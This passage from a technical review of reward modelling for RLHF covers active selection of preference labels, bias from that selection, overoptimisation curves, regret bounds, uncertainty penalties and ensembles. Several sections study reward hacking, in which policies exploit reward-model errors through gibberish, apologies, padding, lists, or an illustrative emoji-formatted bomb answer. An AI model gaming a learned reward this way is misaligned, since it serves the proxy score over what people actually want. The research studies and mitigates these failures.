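Active selection seemed to prevent some failures. On the harmlessness task, random selection lowered Gemma-2B's average accuracy on standard benchmarks by 10 percentage points with one judge and 12 with another, while active selection left it almost unchanged. With the first judge, the standard deviation across three random-selection runs was 16 points, which is consistent with one run losing nearly 30 points and the other two losing almost nothing. In one collapsed run, Gemma-2B gave an empty response to every sampled prompt while its win rate rose above 70%.

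On another dataset, some runs with active selection also collapsed. The average loss exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. Most averages come from only three runs, so this is weak evidence that active selection prevents collapse.

### Informative pairs and useful training examples

The pair that is most informative about labellers' preferences may not be the best example for training a policy. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the same selected data for both purposes. They generated responses to each of about 60,000 prompts using 30 language models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A selection rule picked two responses per prompt, and a large language model scored them to decide which was better. They then trained a reward model and, separately, a policy with DPO on each resulting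 dataset. The table shows the gain in average benchmark score over the starting model.

| Selection rule | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain choice probability | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best response in one posterior draw, worst in another | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's response over a 0.6-billion-parameter model's, without labels | 0.137 | 0.100 |

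Selecting purely for uncertainty gave worse policies than random selection. The reward models from the two methods differed by just under 0.02, the threshold that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. Thompson sampling tended to pair two excellent responses, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.58 out of 5. The rule in the fourth row paired responses that averaged 4.75 and 1.97.

The last row shows that information about the judge's preferences cannot explain all the gains for policies. No judge compared the responses in that dataset, and the larger model's response was simply assumed to be better. The policy probably improved by imitating strong models and becoming less like weak ones. A pair with an obvious winner gives a reward model little new information, but a policy can still learn from it how to write the better response.

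Melikidze and colleagues reran the two rules that seek large gaps with five random seeds. The policies still gained 0.114 and 0.101, far more than with random selection. The reward models gained 0.277 and 0.282 on average, about the same as the 0.278 from the single run with random selection. The rules' apparent advantage for reward models may therefore have been luck.

The saving also depended on whether the pairs were used to train a policy or a reward model. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match training on the complete dataset, a saving of about a third. Much of the gain for policies came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. Random selection did much better with two other training methods than with DPO, but only on large datasets.

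The variety of the candidates also mattered. Selecting responses from only the five largest and five smallest models worked nearly as well as selecting from all 30, but selecting from only the 15 largest produced much worse policies.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, select informative pairs while training a policy directly. Their rule resembles D-optimal design but replaces last-layer features with the gradient of each response's implicit reward with respect to the policy's adapter weights. A pair scores highly if the difference between its two gradients points in a direction that earlier pairs have not covered. In each round, they generated three responses to each of 1,000 prompts and labelled 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs using a public reward model, which also scored the final policies.

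In tests on summaries and long answers with three language models, this rule generally produced higher rewards than random selection for the same number of labels, but Lin and colleagues do not calculate how many labels it saves. On summaries with the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, all the methods performed similarly by the last round. Lin and colleagues expect the methods to differ less for larger models and very noisy labels. Their theory applies to very wide fully connected networks, and they argue that it extends to transformers. Liu and colleagues caution more generally that nobody has fully studied how good such local approximations to a reward model are.

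Lin and colleagues also tested the published method on which Oh and colleagues based their rule. The method worked well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2. They suggest that choosing pairs with large reward gaps helps early, when many of the model's predictions are wrong, but that later the model already ranks most of these pairs correctly.

BAL-PM is the only one of these language-model methods tested on real human choices. Melo and colleagues report that it substantially reduced the labels needed to model those choices and outperformed other Bayesian selection rules. Gleave and Irving had found no significant benefit from ensemble selection on human labels, possibly because their rules, unlike BAL-PM, did not favour varied prompts. Melo and colleagues leave open whether their learned models lead to better policies, and note that the method relies heavily on the quality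 of the base model's features.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Candidates | Labeller | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses from the current model | Reward model with random choices | Offline training | Same win rate with a tenth of the labels |
| Oh and colleagues | Responses from the current model | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Random pairs in the same online training | No consistent gain in win rate |
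| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | Large language model | Random pairs from the same pool | Better policies with a sixth of the labels |
| Lin and colleagues | Three responses per prompt from the current model | Reward model | Random pairs in the same training | Higher reward for the same number of labels |
| Melo and colleagues | Pairs in existing datasets | People | Other Bayesian rules | Fewer labels to predict choices |

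Different baselines explain part of the disagreement. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, random selection already used fresh responses and frequent updates. Their result should therefore be compared with the saving Asghari and colleagues found in moving from online to information-directed training, not with the full tenfold saving.

The two teams also used the labels differently. After each batch, Asghari and colleagues used their reward model to score 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts, then trained the policy on the best and worst of them. A more accurate reward model therefore improved training on many responses that nobody had labelled. In DPO, by contrast, each label affects training only through the pair it belongs to. Asghari and colleagues also tried methods without a reward model and found that they were not competitive.

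DPO may also make large reward gaps a poor selection criterion. It scales the update from each pair by $\sigma(-g)$, where $g$ is the current gap in implicit reward in favour of the chosen response. The factor is 0.5 when the gap is zero and 0.05 when it is 3. If a rule selects the pairs with the largest gaps under the current policy, labels that agree with the policy therefore barely change it, while labels that disagree produce large updates even if they are wrong. Melikidze and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring gaps with a separate ensemble. They began DPO only after collecting the data, so every pair started with a gap of zero.

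Oh and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves modern models so little to learn from preferences that random pairs are enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because Asghari and colleagues used a larger model, which still benefited from selection. Their 200,000 prompts may have left more to learn than the 10,000 examples in each of Oh and colleagues' tasks.

The best support for posterior-based selection therefore comes from a favourable case, in which a reward model was trained online on the preferences of one simulated labeller that follows Bradley-Terry exactly. The same simulator was used to measure the final win rates, so they could not reveal faults in its judgement. It is unknown how much of the saving would remain with many human labellers who disagree.

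### Selected labels are a biased sample

Active selection usually favours difficult pairs, so the average loss on the selected pairs differs from the average loss on the whole pool. Suppose a reward model gets 10% of 900 easy pairs wrong and 40% of 100 hard pairs wrong. Its error rate on the whole pool is 13%. If half the labelled pairs are hard, the error rate on the labelled pairs is 25%.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, correct this by giving less weight to the pairs that a rule was more likely to select. With $N$ pairs in the pool and $M$ labels, the weight of the $m$-th label is

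$$v_m=1+\frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m}-1\right)$$

where $q_m$ is the probability with which the rule picked that pair from those remaining. Every weight is 1 if selection is uniformly random or if every pair ends up with a label. In the example, ignoring small corrections for pairs already used, each hard pair gets a weight of 0.2 and each easy pair a weight of 1.8. The weighted error rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 40% + 0.5 × 1.8 × 10%, which gives the correct 13%.

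The correction works fully only if every remaining pair has some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the highest-scoring pair gives the others no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into selection probabilities, or choosing at random some of the time.

For evaluation, they find that the weights usually help and have little downside. Developers can easily overlook the weights when they reuse training data for validation. Christiano and colleagues, for example, set their regularisation strength using held-out comparisons from those selected by their ensemble, so they were measuring performance on pairs over which the ensemble's members had disagreed.

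In training, the weights improved linear regression, where unusual points had pulled the line away from the rest of the data, but slightly harmed a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits. Farquhar and colleagues explain the harm by a second bias, overfitting, which makes the loss on training data too low. Selecting hard examples makes it too high, so the two biases partly cancel, and removing only one can make the model worse. A linear head on frozen features may behave more like the regression, and a fully fine-tuned reward model more like the neural network.

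Labels selected for one model may also save less when a developer reuses them for another, because data that suits one model can suit another poorly. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2B on two different sets of examples, then trained both versions on each of three preference datasets. The dataset that gave one version its highest win rate gave the other its lowest.

### When a posterior can ignore the selection rule

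A Bayesian has a reason not to correct for selection. Let $q_t$ now be the pair selected at step $t$, $c_t$ the labeller's choice, and $D_{t-1}$ all the earlier pairs and choices. If the rule looks only at $D_{t-1}$, perhaps with some added randomness, the probability of everything recorded is

$$p(q_{1:n},c_{1:n}\mid r)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}s(q_t\mid D_{t-1})\;p(c_t\mid q_t,r)$$

where $s$ is the probability that the rule selects $q_t$. The selection terms do not contain the reward function $r$, so they multiply every candidate's likelihood by the same number and cancel in Bayes' rule. The posterior is the same as if the developer had fixed the list of pairs in advance. Asking about a pair reveals nothing about the reward beyond what the earlier labels already revealed.

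The cancellation fails if selection depends on information missing from the data. For example, if a developer deletes labels that contradict the current reward model, whether a label is kept depends on the choice it records. Treating the remaining labels as a complete record would then make the posterior too confident in the current model. The developer must also keep any early labels that guided the selection. Without them, the list of selected pairs still carries some of their information about the reward, so the formula without selection terms no longer gives the right posterior.

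Farquhar and colleagues attribute this defence to David MacKay, who noted the bias in 1992 but dismissed it, citing the likelihood principle, which holds that data should affect conclusions only through the likelihood. They reply that the principle is controversial and that his argument assumes a well-specified model. If the model is misspecified, Bayes' rule still cancels the selection terms, but the selected pairs determine which wrong reward function fits best.

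In the earlier poem example, labellers choose the blunt critique A over the gentle critique B 58% of the time, but the best Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of labels on all three pairs gives A only a 44% chance of being preferred to B. A rule that selects close contests would keep choosing A and B for labelling. If that pair received 80% of the labels and the other two pairs 10% each, the best fit would give A a 56% chance. When the other two pairs have equal shares, the fit ranks A above B once more than half of the labels are on A and B.

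With enough labels, the posterior would put almost all its probability on one order or the other, depending on the selection rule, and its width would not reveal that dependence. A larger network would not help, because no three scores can reproduce these win rates.

Weighting each label's log-likelihood by $v_m$ would recover the fit that random selection gives. But the weighted likelihood would no longer be the probability of the recorded choices. A label with a weight of 1.8 counts as almost two labels, so the width of the posterior loses its usual meaning. The weights also recover only the best fit for the pool, and if the pool has equal numbers of the three pairs, that fit still predicts the wrong winner between A and B.

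## How learned rewards behave beyond their training data

Almost all the responses that a reward model scores in use are absent from its training data. The prompt may be new, the response may take an unfamiliar form, such as a new layout or another language model's style, or a policy may have produced the response because training pushed it towards high scores. New prompts and forms do not systematically push errors in one direction, so the reward model will overrate some of these responses and underrate others, but optimising for high scores favours the responses it overrates.

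### New prompts and new wording

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% of these came from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In most of the tests, a reward model must score one good response above three worse ones. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which compares only two responses at a time. The harder format explains part of the drop, because a model that ranks 95% of pairs correctly would put the good response first only 86% of the time if its errors on the three pairs were independent. The best model in 2025 averaged 84% overall but scored only 66% on prompts with a precise constraint, such as answering without the letter "u".

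*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models by changing the form of RewardBench's questions and answers in 28 ways that should not affect which response is better, including paraphrases, typos and extra quotation marks. In RewardBench's maths problems, every correct solution puts its answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. Swapping these layouts could cut a reward model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so the layout must have influenced the scores.

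They also trained a reward model with an added penalty for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. The table compares this model's accuracy with a standard model's, before and after the changes.

| Type of question | Standard: before | Standard: after | With penalty: before | With penalty: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
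| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty also helped with typos and layout changes, although training used only paraphrases. On safety questions, however, the model with the penalty was less accurate both before and after the changes, so its smaller drop in accuracy is not an improvement. Because the labels don't include the assumption that paraphrases deserve equal scores, Wu and colleagues added it themselves, much as a Bayesian would put it in the prior.

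### Why optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from a policy and returns the one with the highest score. Each score is the true reward plus an error. A high score can come from a high true reward or a positive error, so the selected response tends to have both, even if the errors average zero over all responses.

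Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the effect for a simple case. If true rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed around zero, a response with score $s$ has an expected true reward of

$$s\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{true reward})+\operatorname{Var}(\text{error})}$$

When the true reward and the error both have variance 1, error makes up half of a response's score on average. The highest-scoring of 100 responses has an average score of 3.55, of which about 1.77 is true reward and 1.77 is error.

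True quality still rises with $n$ in this case, but more slowly than the score. Quality can fall if the reward model greatly overrates some bad responses. Suppose the model scores 999 in 1,000 responses correctly, and their true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The remaining one is gibberish with a true reward of −5, which the model scores at 10.

| Responses sampled | Chance that one is gibberish | Average score of the winner | Average true reward of the winner |
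|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.90 | 1.66 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 3.22 | 1.79 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.51 | −1.97 |

An ordinary test would barely detect the fault, because only one in 500 random pairs contains gibberish. A developer who watched only the score would see it improve steadily.

Reinforcement learning can go further than best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns only responses that the original policy already produces from time to time. Each step of reinforcement learning starts from the policy that the previous step produced, so an extremely rare response can become common, and training can then find even stranger responses near it. Liu and colleagues describe the result as decision-making under misspecification combined with a shift in the data. A reward model can predict accurately on the original responses and still be wrong about those that training makes common.

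A policy can exploit even a small error in a reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This would matter little for ranking two ordinary answers, but a policy trained on those scores can raise its own by apologising every time.

### Low average error with high regret

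Lukas Fluri (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, summarises a mathematical analysis by Fluri, Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others of how badly this can go. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the training distribution $D$, divided by the range of the true reward. They measure the resulting policy by its regret,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max_\pi J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)}{\max_\pi J(\pi)-\min_\pi J(\pi)}$$

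where $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of policy $\pi$. Regret is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst. They call $D$ safe, for an error limit $\epsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with error at most $\epsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

Their main negative result is that $D$ is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least $L$ and the situations and actions it produces have a total probability of less than $\epsilon$ under $D$. The proof constructs a reward model that is correct everywhere except on what this policy does, where it gives the highest possible reward. The average error is below $\epsilon$ because the training data hardly ever contains that behaviour, yet the bad policy is optimal under the reward model.

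For example, suppose users ask a chatbot for instructions to build a bomb. Half of the responses in the training data are refusals, with a true reward of 1. Another 49% are ordinary harmful answers, and the remaining 1% are harmful answers with an emoji in place of every space. Both kinds of harmful answer have a true reward of 0. A reward model scores the refusals and ordinary harmful answers correctly but gives the emoji answers a reward of 1.1. The model's average error is 0.011, and it misorders only 1% of random pairs. The policy that maximises the learned reward always gives bomb instructions with emojis, so its regret is 1.

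Fluri and colleagues also prove a positive result. If $D$ gives every situation and action some probability, then a small enough error does guarantee low regret. A sufficient condition is

$$\epsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\operatorname{range}J}{\operatorname{range}R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $R$ is the true reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $D(s,a)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$. In the chatbot example, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 in this way requires an average error below 0.0007. For real text the smallest probability is practically zero, so the condition is impossible to meet.

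A developer can't always choose a safe training distribution. If the error limit is $\epsilon$ and there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose behaviour never overlaps, every distribution is unsafe, because the probabilities of their behaviour can't add up to more than 1 and at least one policy's behaviour must get at most $\epsilon$. With an error limit of 0.01, a hundred distinct styles of harmful answer are enough to make every distribution unsafe.

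A penalty for leaving the reference policy changes the conditions for the problem but does not remove it. The bad behaviour must then have probability at most $\epsilon/(1+C)$ under $D$, where the constant $C$ depends partly on the penalty. In the example, suppose the reference policy gives the three kinds of answer as often as they appear in the training data. Under a KL penalty of size $\tau$, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's score.

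| KL penalty $\tau$ | Refusals | Ordinary harmful answers | Emoji answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 49% | 1% |
| 1 | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| 0.02 | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| 0.01 | 0.2% | 0% | 99.8% |

Weakening the penalty at first makes the chatbot safer, because the reward model is right about most harmful answers, but weakening it further makes the chatbot worse than the reference policy. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) derives an exact formula for the reward lost by optimising a learned reward instead of the true one. The loss depends on $e^{\text{error}/\tau}$, so errors matter exponentially more as the penalty $\tau$ shrinks. In the table, the odds of an emoji answer against a refusal rise from about 1 to 18 to about 3 to 1 when $\tau$ falls from 0.1 to 0.02.

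These are worst cases. As Fluri notes, deep learning usually does better, and the definition of safety ignores how likely training is to find the harmful reward model. A posterior would provide that probability. If labels on other harmful answers make it very unlikely that adding emojis makes a harmful answer good, the posterior can rule out the harmful reward model without any labels on emoji answers. This works only if the prior links the two kinds of answer, because the labels alone are equally consistent with a high or low score for the emoji answers.

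### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of this effect in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, optimised policies against these smaller models, and scored the results with the gold model.

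They wrote the distance from the initial policy as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. The gold score then followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method, with $\alpha$ setting how fast quality rises at first and $\beta$ how soon the errors take over. Both curves rise, peak and fall back to the starting level. For best-of-$n$ the peak comes halfway to that point, at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and for reinforcement learning it comes 37% of the way. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

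Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger policies gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same distance from the initial policy. The KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

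The gold score fell as the learned score rose, which could not have happened if the learned reward's errors had been normally distributed and independent of true quality. The errors may instead have been concentrated on bad responses, as in the gibberish example, or they may have been unrelated to quality but occasionally enormous.

Later work shows that a reward model's benchmark accuracy is an unreliable guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses and found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks. But picking the best of 16 is mild optimisation, with a KL divergence from the original policy of at most about 1.8 nats. When they trained policies by reinforcement learning on 17 reward models, the worst reward models had low benchmark scores, but those scoring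 between about 50 and 69 all gave similar results. Some high-scoring reward models led to poor policies because they came from a different base model than the policy did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were correlated with worse policies.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) examines reasoning models that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue training on their own new responses. It finds that keeping the model closer to the reference policy in the first stage can amplify reward hacking, the exploitation of a reward model's errors, when the model produces responses unlike the training data in the second stage. Developers usually assume that staying closer in the first stage makes the second one safer.

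### Whether uncertainty grows where it should

A posterior could protect a policy if it became wide wherever the reward model overrates responses. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the score $r$ based on the posterior standard deviation $u$:

$$r(x,y)-k\,u(x,y)\qquad\text{or}\qquad r(x,y)-k\,u(x,y)^2$$

where $k$ sets the size of the penalty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which penalises unfamiliar responses in best-of-$n$ sampling, states what such a penalty must achieve. The reduced score should never exceed the true reward, and for good responses it should be close to it. A penalty that is large for everything unusual meets only the first requirement, because it also rejects unusually good answers.

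In *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024) tested both formulas with a Laplace approximation over a reward model's adapter weights. The Bayesian reward model had 70 million parameters, and a model with seven billion stood in for human judges and supplied the gold scores. They sampled 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Without a penalty, the gold score eventually fell as the number of responses increased. Subtracting the penalty gave considerably better results, with a larger effect at larger sample sizes, where the selected responses were more extreme. An ensemble also did much better than a single reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty improved it further. Yang and colleagues report that the method also gave the highest gold score in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty.

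The variance penalty did perhaps slightly better than the standard deviation penalty. One possible reason is the undetermined constant in every reward model's scores. Suppose response A scores 3 with a standard deviation of 0.5, response B scores 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and $k=2$. A ranks higher under both penalties. If uncertainty about the constant adds 25 to both variances, the standard deviations become 5.02 and 5.39, and B now ranks higher under the standard deviation penalty. The variance penalty subtracts an extra 50 from both scores, so A still ranks higher.

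Uncertainty also grows faster in some directions than in others. In the earlier example of a linear reward with two features, 100 labels gave the first feature a weight of about 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.23, while the second kept its prior standard deviation of 1. Suppose the first feature is length, and optimisation produces a response ten units longer than anything in the data. Its score rises by 11 with a standard deviation of 2.3. Even after a penalty of two standard deviations, the gain is 6.4, so the policy will keep writing longer responses. A response ten units out along the second feature gains nothing on average and has a standard deviation of 10, so the same penalty lowers its score by 20 and the policy avoids it.

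Posterior uncertainty is high for qualities that the labels never tested, but low for well-tested trends, even when they are extrapolated beyond the data. If people like a little more detail but dislike rambling, the true reward rises with detail at first and then falls beyond the data. A linear model cannot represent that change, so its posterior uncertainty does not account for the resulting error.

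Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found errors of this kind in ensembles trained on human labels. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and, for every task, fine-tuned each one into five reward models. The 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

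They then compared two kinds of five-member ensemble. Summaries chosen by best-of-$n$ beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared one pretrained model, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. This supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that members built on the same pretrained model are too alike. Averaging the members' scores usually worked about as well as also subtracting their standard deviation, so most of the benefit came from cancelling individual errors, not from measuring uncertainty.

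Policies trained with reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all the reward models in the ensemble shared. Summaries doubled in length and copied twice as much from the original post, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. The policy for a helpful assistant ended up writing about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists, and they were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. The reward models seem to have extrapolated too far from the slight preference for longer summaries in the labels. Their preference for lists may instead have come from something they shared before they were trained on the labels, like the value biases that reward models inherit from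 pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate the same way. They expect the same problem with dropout and epistemic neural networks. Their results were less favourable than those of *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), which used labels from a gold model. Yang and colleagues also used gold labels, so their success may not carry over to human labels.

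Monteiro Paes and colleagues have since proved a matching result. As independently trained members are added to an ensemble, the policy trained on their average score approaches the one that the average over all possible members would give. This is the policy for the true reward if the members' errors average out to zero, but adding members does not remove a bias they share. The proof also bounds how much a small difference between two rewards can affect the policy, but with rewards between −1 and 1 and a KL penalty of 0.1, the constant in the bound can be almost five billion.

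*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where the members of an ensemble disagree or where human ratings vary, and reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in small grid worlds. A grid world has few states, so the members can disagree in most of the states where the reward is wrong, but with text there are far more ways for them all to be wrong together.

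### Collecting new labels during optimisation

A developer can also get labels on whatever the optimised policy produces. This makes the responses that the policy is exploiting common in the training data, which is what the regret theorem suggests doing. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on tasks without a checkable answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for AI alignment research. A stronger language model stood in for the human expert and gave each sample a detailed critique and a score out of 100.

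A copy of the weaker model graded responses during training. In the prompt-based version, the expert model wrote a grading guide after comparing ten of its own critiques with the weak grader's. Ye and Benton generated many guides in parallel and used the three whose scores correlated best with the expert's. They trained the policy for 50 steps at a time and had the expert score 100 new samples after each block. If the expert's average score had fallen significantly, they stopped, collected new critiques and generated new guides. They checked often because they found overoptimisation hard to reverse.

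In a second version, they fine-tuned the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques. This grader was more robust, so they updated it every few hundred steps instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall. The table compares both versions with training directly on the expert's scores. Direct training took on the order of 100,000 samples and raised the expert's scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans.

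| Task and grader | Expert samples compared with direct training | Share of the improvement recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, weak grader without updates | Only to decide when to stop | 8% |
| Stories, updated prompts | One fiftieth | Up to 35% |
| Stories, fine-tuned grader | As little as one twentieth | About 80% |
| Stories, fine-tuned grader with more data | One third | 100% |
| Plans, weak grader without updates | Only to decide when to stop | 39% |
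| Plans, updated prompts | One thirtieth | About 35% |
| Plans, fine-tuned grader | One tenth | 100% |

Waiting for overoptimisation before asking the expert was the less successful approach. Expert reward barely improved after the first prompt update, and for research plans the procedure did no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Updating the weights worked much better, but only with written critiques. When the grader learned from the expert's scores alone, overoptimisation occurred within 200 steps of every update. A critique can explain why a story is bad, which helps the grader judge other stories with the same fault, whereas a grader given only a score has to work out how to generalise from it.

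Ye and Benton also tried having the expert critique the samples on which the grader's repeated scores varied most, or those on which the grader and expert disagreed most. Neither method was better than picking samples at random. This is weak evidence against selecting samples by epistemic uncertainty, because they measured the grader's correlation with the expert rather than the final policy, and because the variation between one grader's repeated scores may be mostly noise.

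The experiments cover two tasks with one or two runs per method. The same expert model supplied the feedback and judged the outcome, so the experiments can't show whether the policies exploited that model's mistakes. Repeated labelling corrects only errors the policy has already found. If there are a hundred styles of harmful answer, a policy could, in the worst case, move to a new one after each update.

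Another approach is to update the reward model without collecting new human preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* finds that the policy's internal states differ between when it is exploiting the reward model and when it is answering normally. It therefore feeds those states to the reward model, which adapts as the policy changes. This may help detect a known kind of failure, but it provides no new information about what people prefer.

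### Questions or assumptions

In an online forum debate about how AI could learn human values, one participant argued that a system could avoid these failures by asking people about the right cases. The system would find all the generalisations of its data that seem reasonable, construct cases on which they disagree, and ask people about those cases until few generalisations remain. It would need to recognise when its models might not apply and ask, but it wouldn't have to generalise perfectly. On this view, learning values is the same problem as recognising objects in images, so better general-purpose learning algorithms would solve both.

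The other participant replied that data never determines how to generalise beyond it, so that information must come entirely from the model and the training procedure. Dropout, for example, improves image classifiers because it favours smooth boundaries between categories, which people already know real categories mostly have. Someone has to work out which assumptions suit human values in the same way, because two people can agree about every everyday case and still disagree about an unfamiliar one.

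If the list of candidates contains the right generalisation, 20 questions are enough to find it among a million, provided each answer is reliable and rules out half of the remaining candidates. Choosing comparisons by information gain works the same way, and both methods fail when the right answer is not on the list. The members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles agreed that longer summaries were better, so a search for disagreement would not have produced a question about length.

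The participant who favoured asking questions pointed out that a system can transfer the missing knowledge from other data, so designers need not supply it. Pretraining does this on an enormous scale, but it only changes where the assumptions come from, and the system still needs them. Wu and colleagues' penalty for treating paraphrases differently and a preference for rewards with short descriptions are both assumptions that designers chose deliberately.

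The participants also disagreed about whether people's answers can be trusted on unusual cases. The cases where plausible generalisations differ will often be ones people have never considered, and people may answer confidently but inconsistently. The participant who favoured asking people replied that they could have more time to reflect. The critic wanted the system to model how people make such mistakes and interpret their answers accordingly. In Bayesian terms, this requires a better likelihood, which again has to come from assumptions about people as well as from their answers.

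## Policies that carry limited information, and the posterior hidden in KL-penalised training

Interpreting labels correctly requires assumptions about how people choose. Cognitive scientists have proposed that fitting a choice to the situation takes mental effort, so people partly fall back on whatever they choose most often. This idea, called policy compression, is missing from the Bradley-Terry model. It leads to almost the same formula as the KL penalty in RLHF, and that formula has a Bayesian interpretation.

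### Trading reward for information

Liu, Gershman and Bari (2025), in *Quantifying the Cost of Context Sensitivity in Decision-Making*, give the example of a doctor who could fit every treatment to the patient. This takes effort, so doctors often prescribe something that works reasonably well for most people. The theory measures the effort by the mutual information between situations $s$ and actions $a$:

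$$I(S;A)=\sum_s P(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{P(a)}$$

Here $P(s)$ is how often each situation occurs and $P(a)$ is how often the policy takes each action overall. The information is zero if the policy acts the same way in every situation, and highest when its actions depend strongly on the situation. A policy with low information can still need a long description. For example, a policy that always outputs the same thousand random words carries no information about its situation but takes many bits to write down.

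Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected reward for action $a$ in situation $s$. The task is to maximise average reward while keeping the mutual information $I(S;A)$ below some capacity. This is equivalent to maximising $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[Q(S,A)] - I(S;A)$, where $1/\beta$ is the extra reward per unit of additional information at the optimum.

Suppose first that the frequencies $P(a)$ are fixed. Each situation is then a separate problem, which is to choose probabilities that maximise

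$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\big[\beta Q(s,a)+\log P(a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

Because the probabilities must add up to one, the term in brackets has to be equal for all actions at the maximum. This gives

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$$

The frequencies must also match the policy they produce. A standard algorithm finds the solution by alternating between updating the policy and recalculating its frequencies.

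In the doctor's case, suppose two thirds of patients need treatment A and one third need B, the right treatment is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and $\beta=2$.

| Policy | Right for patients who need A | Right for patients who need B | Average reward | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | 95% | 74% | 0.88 | 0.39 bits |
| Same $\beta$, without $P(a)$ | 88% | 88% | 0.88 | 0.43 bits |
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0.67 | 0 |
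| Always right | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0.92 bits |

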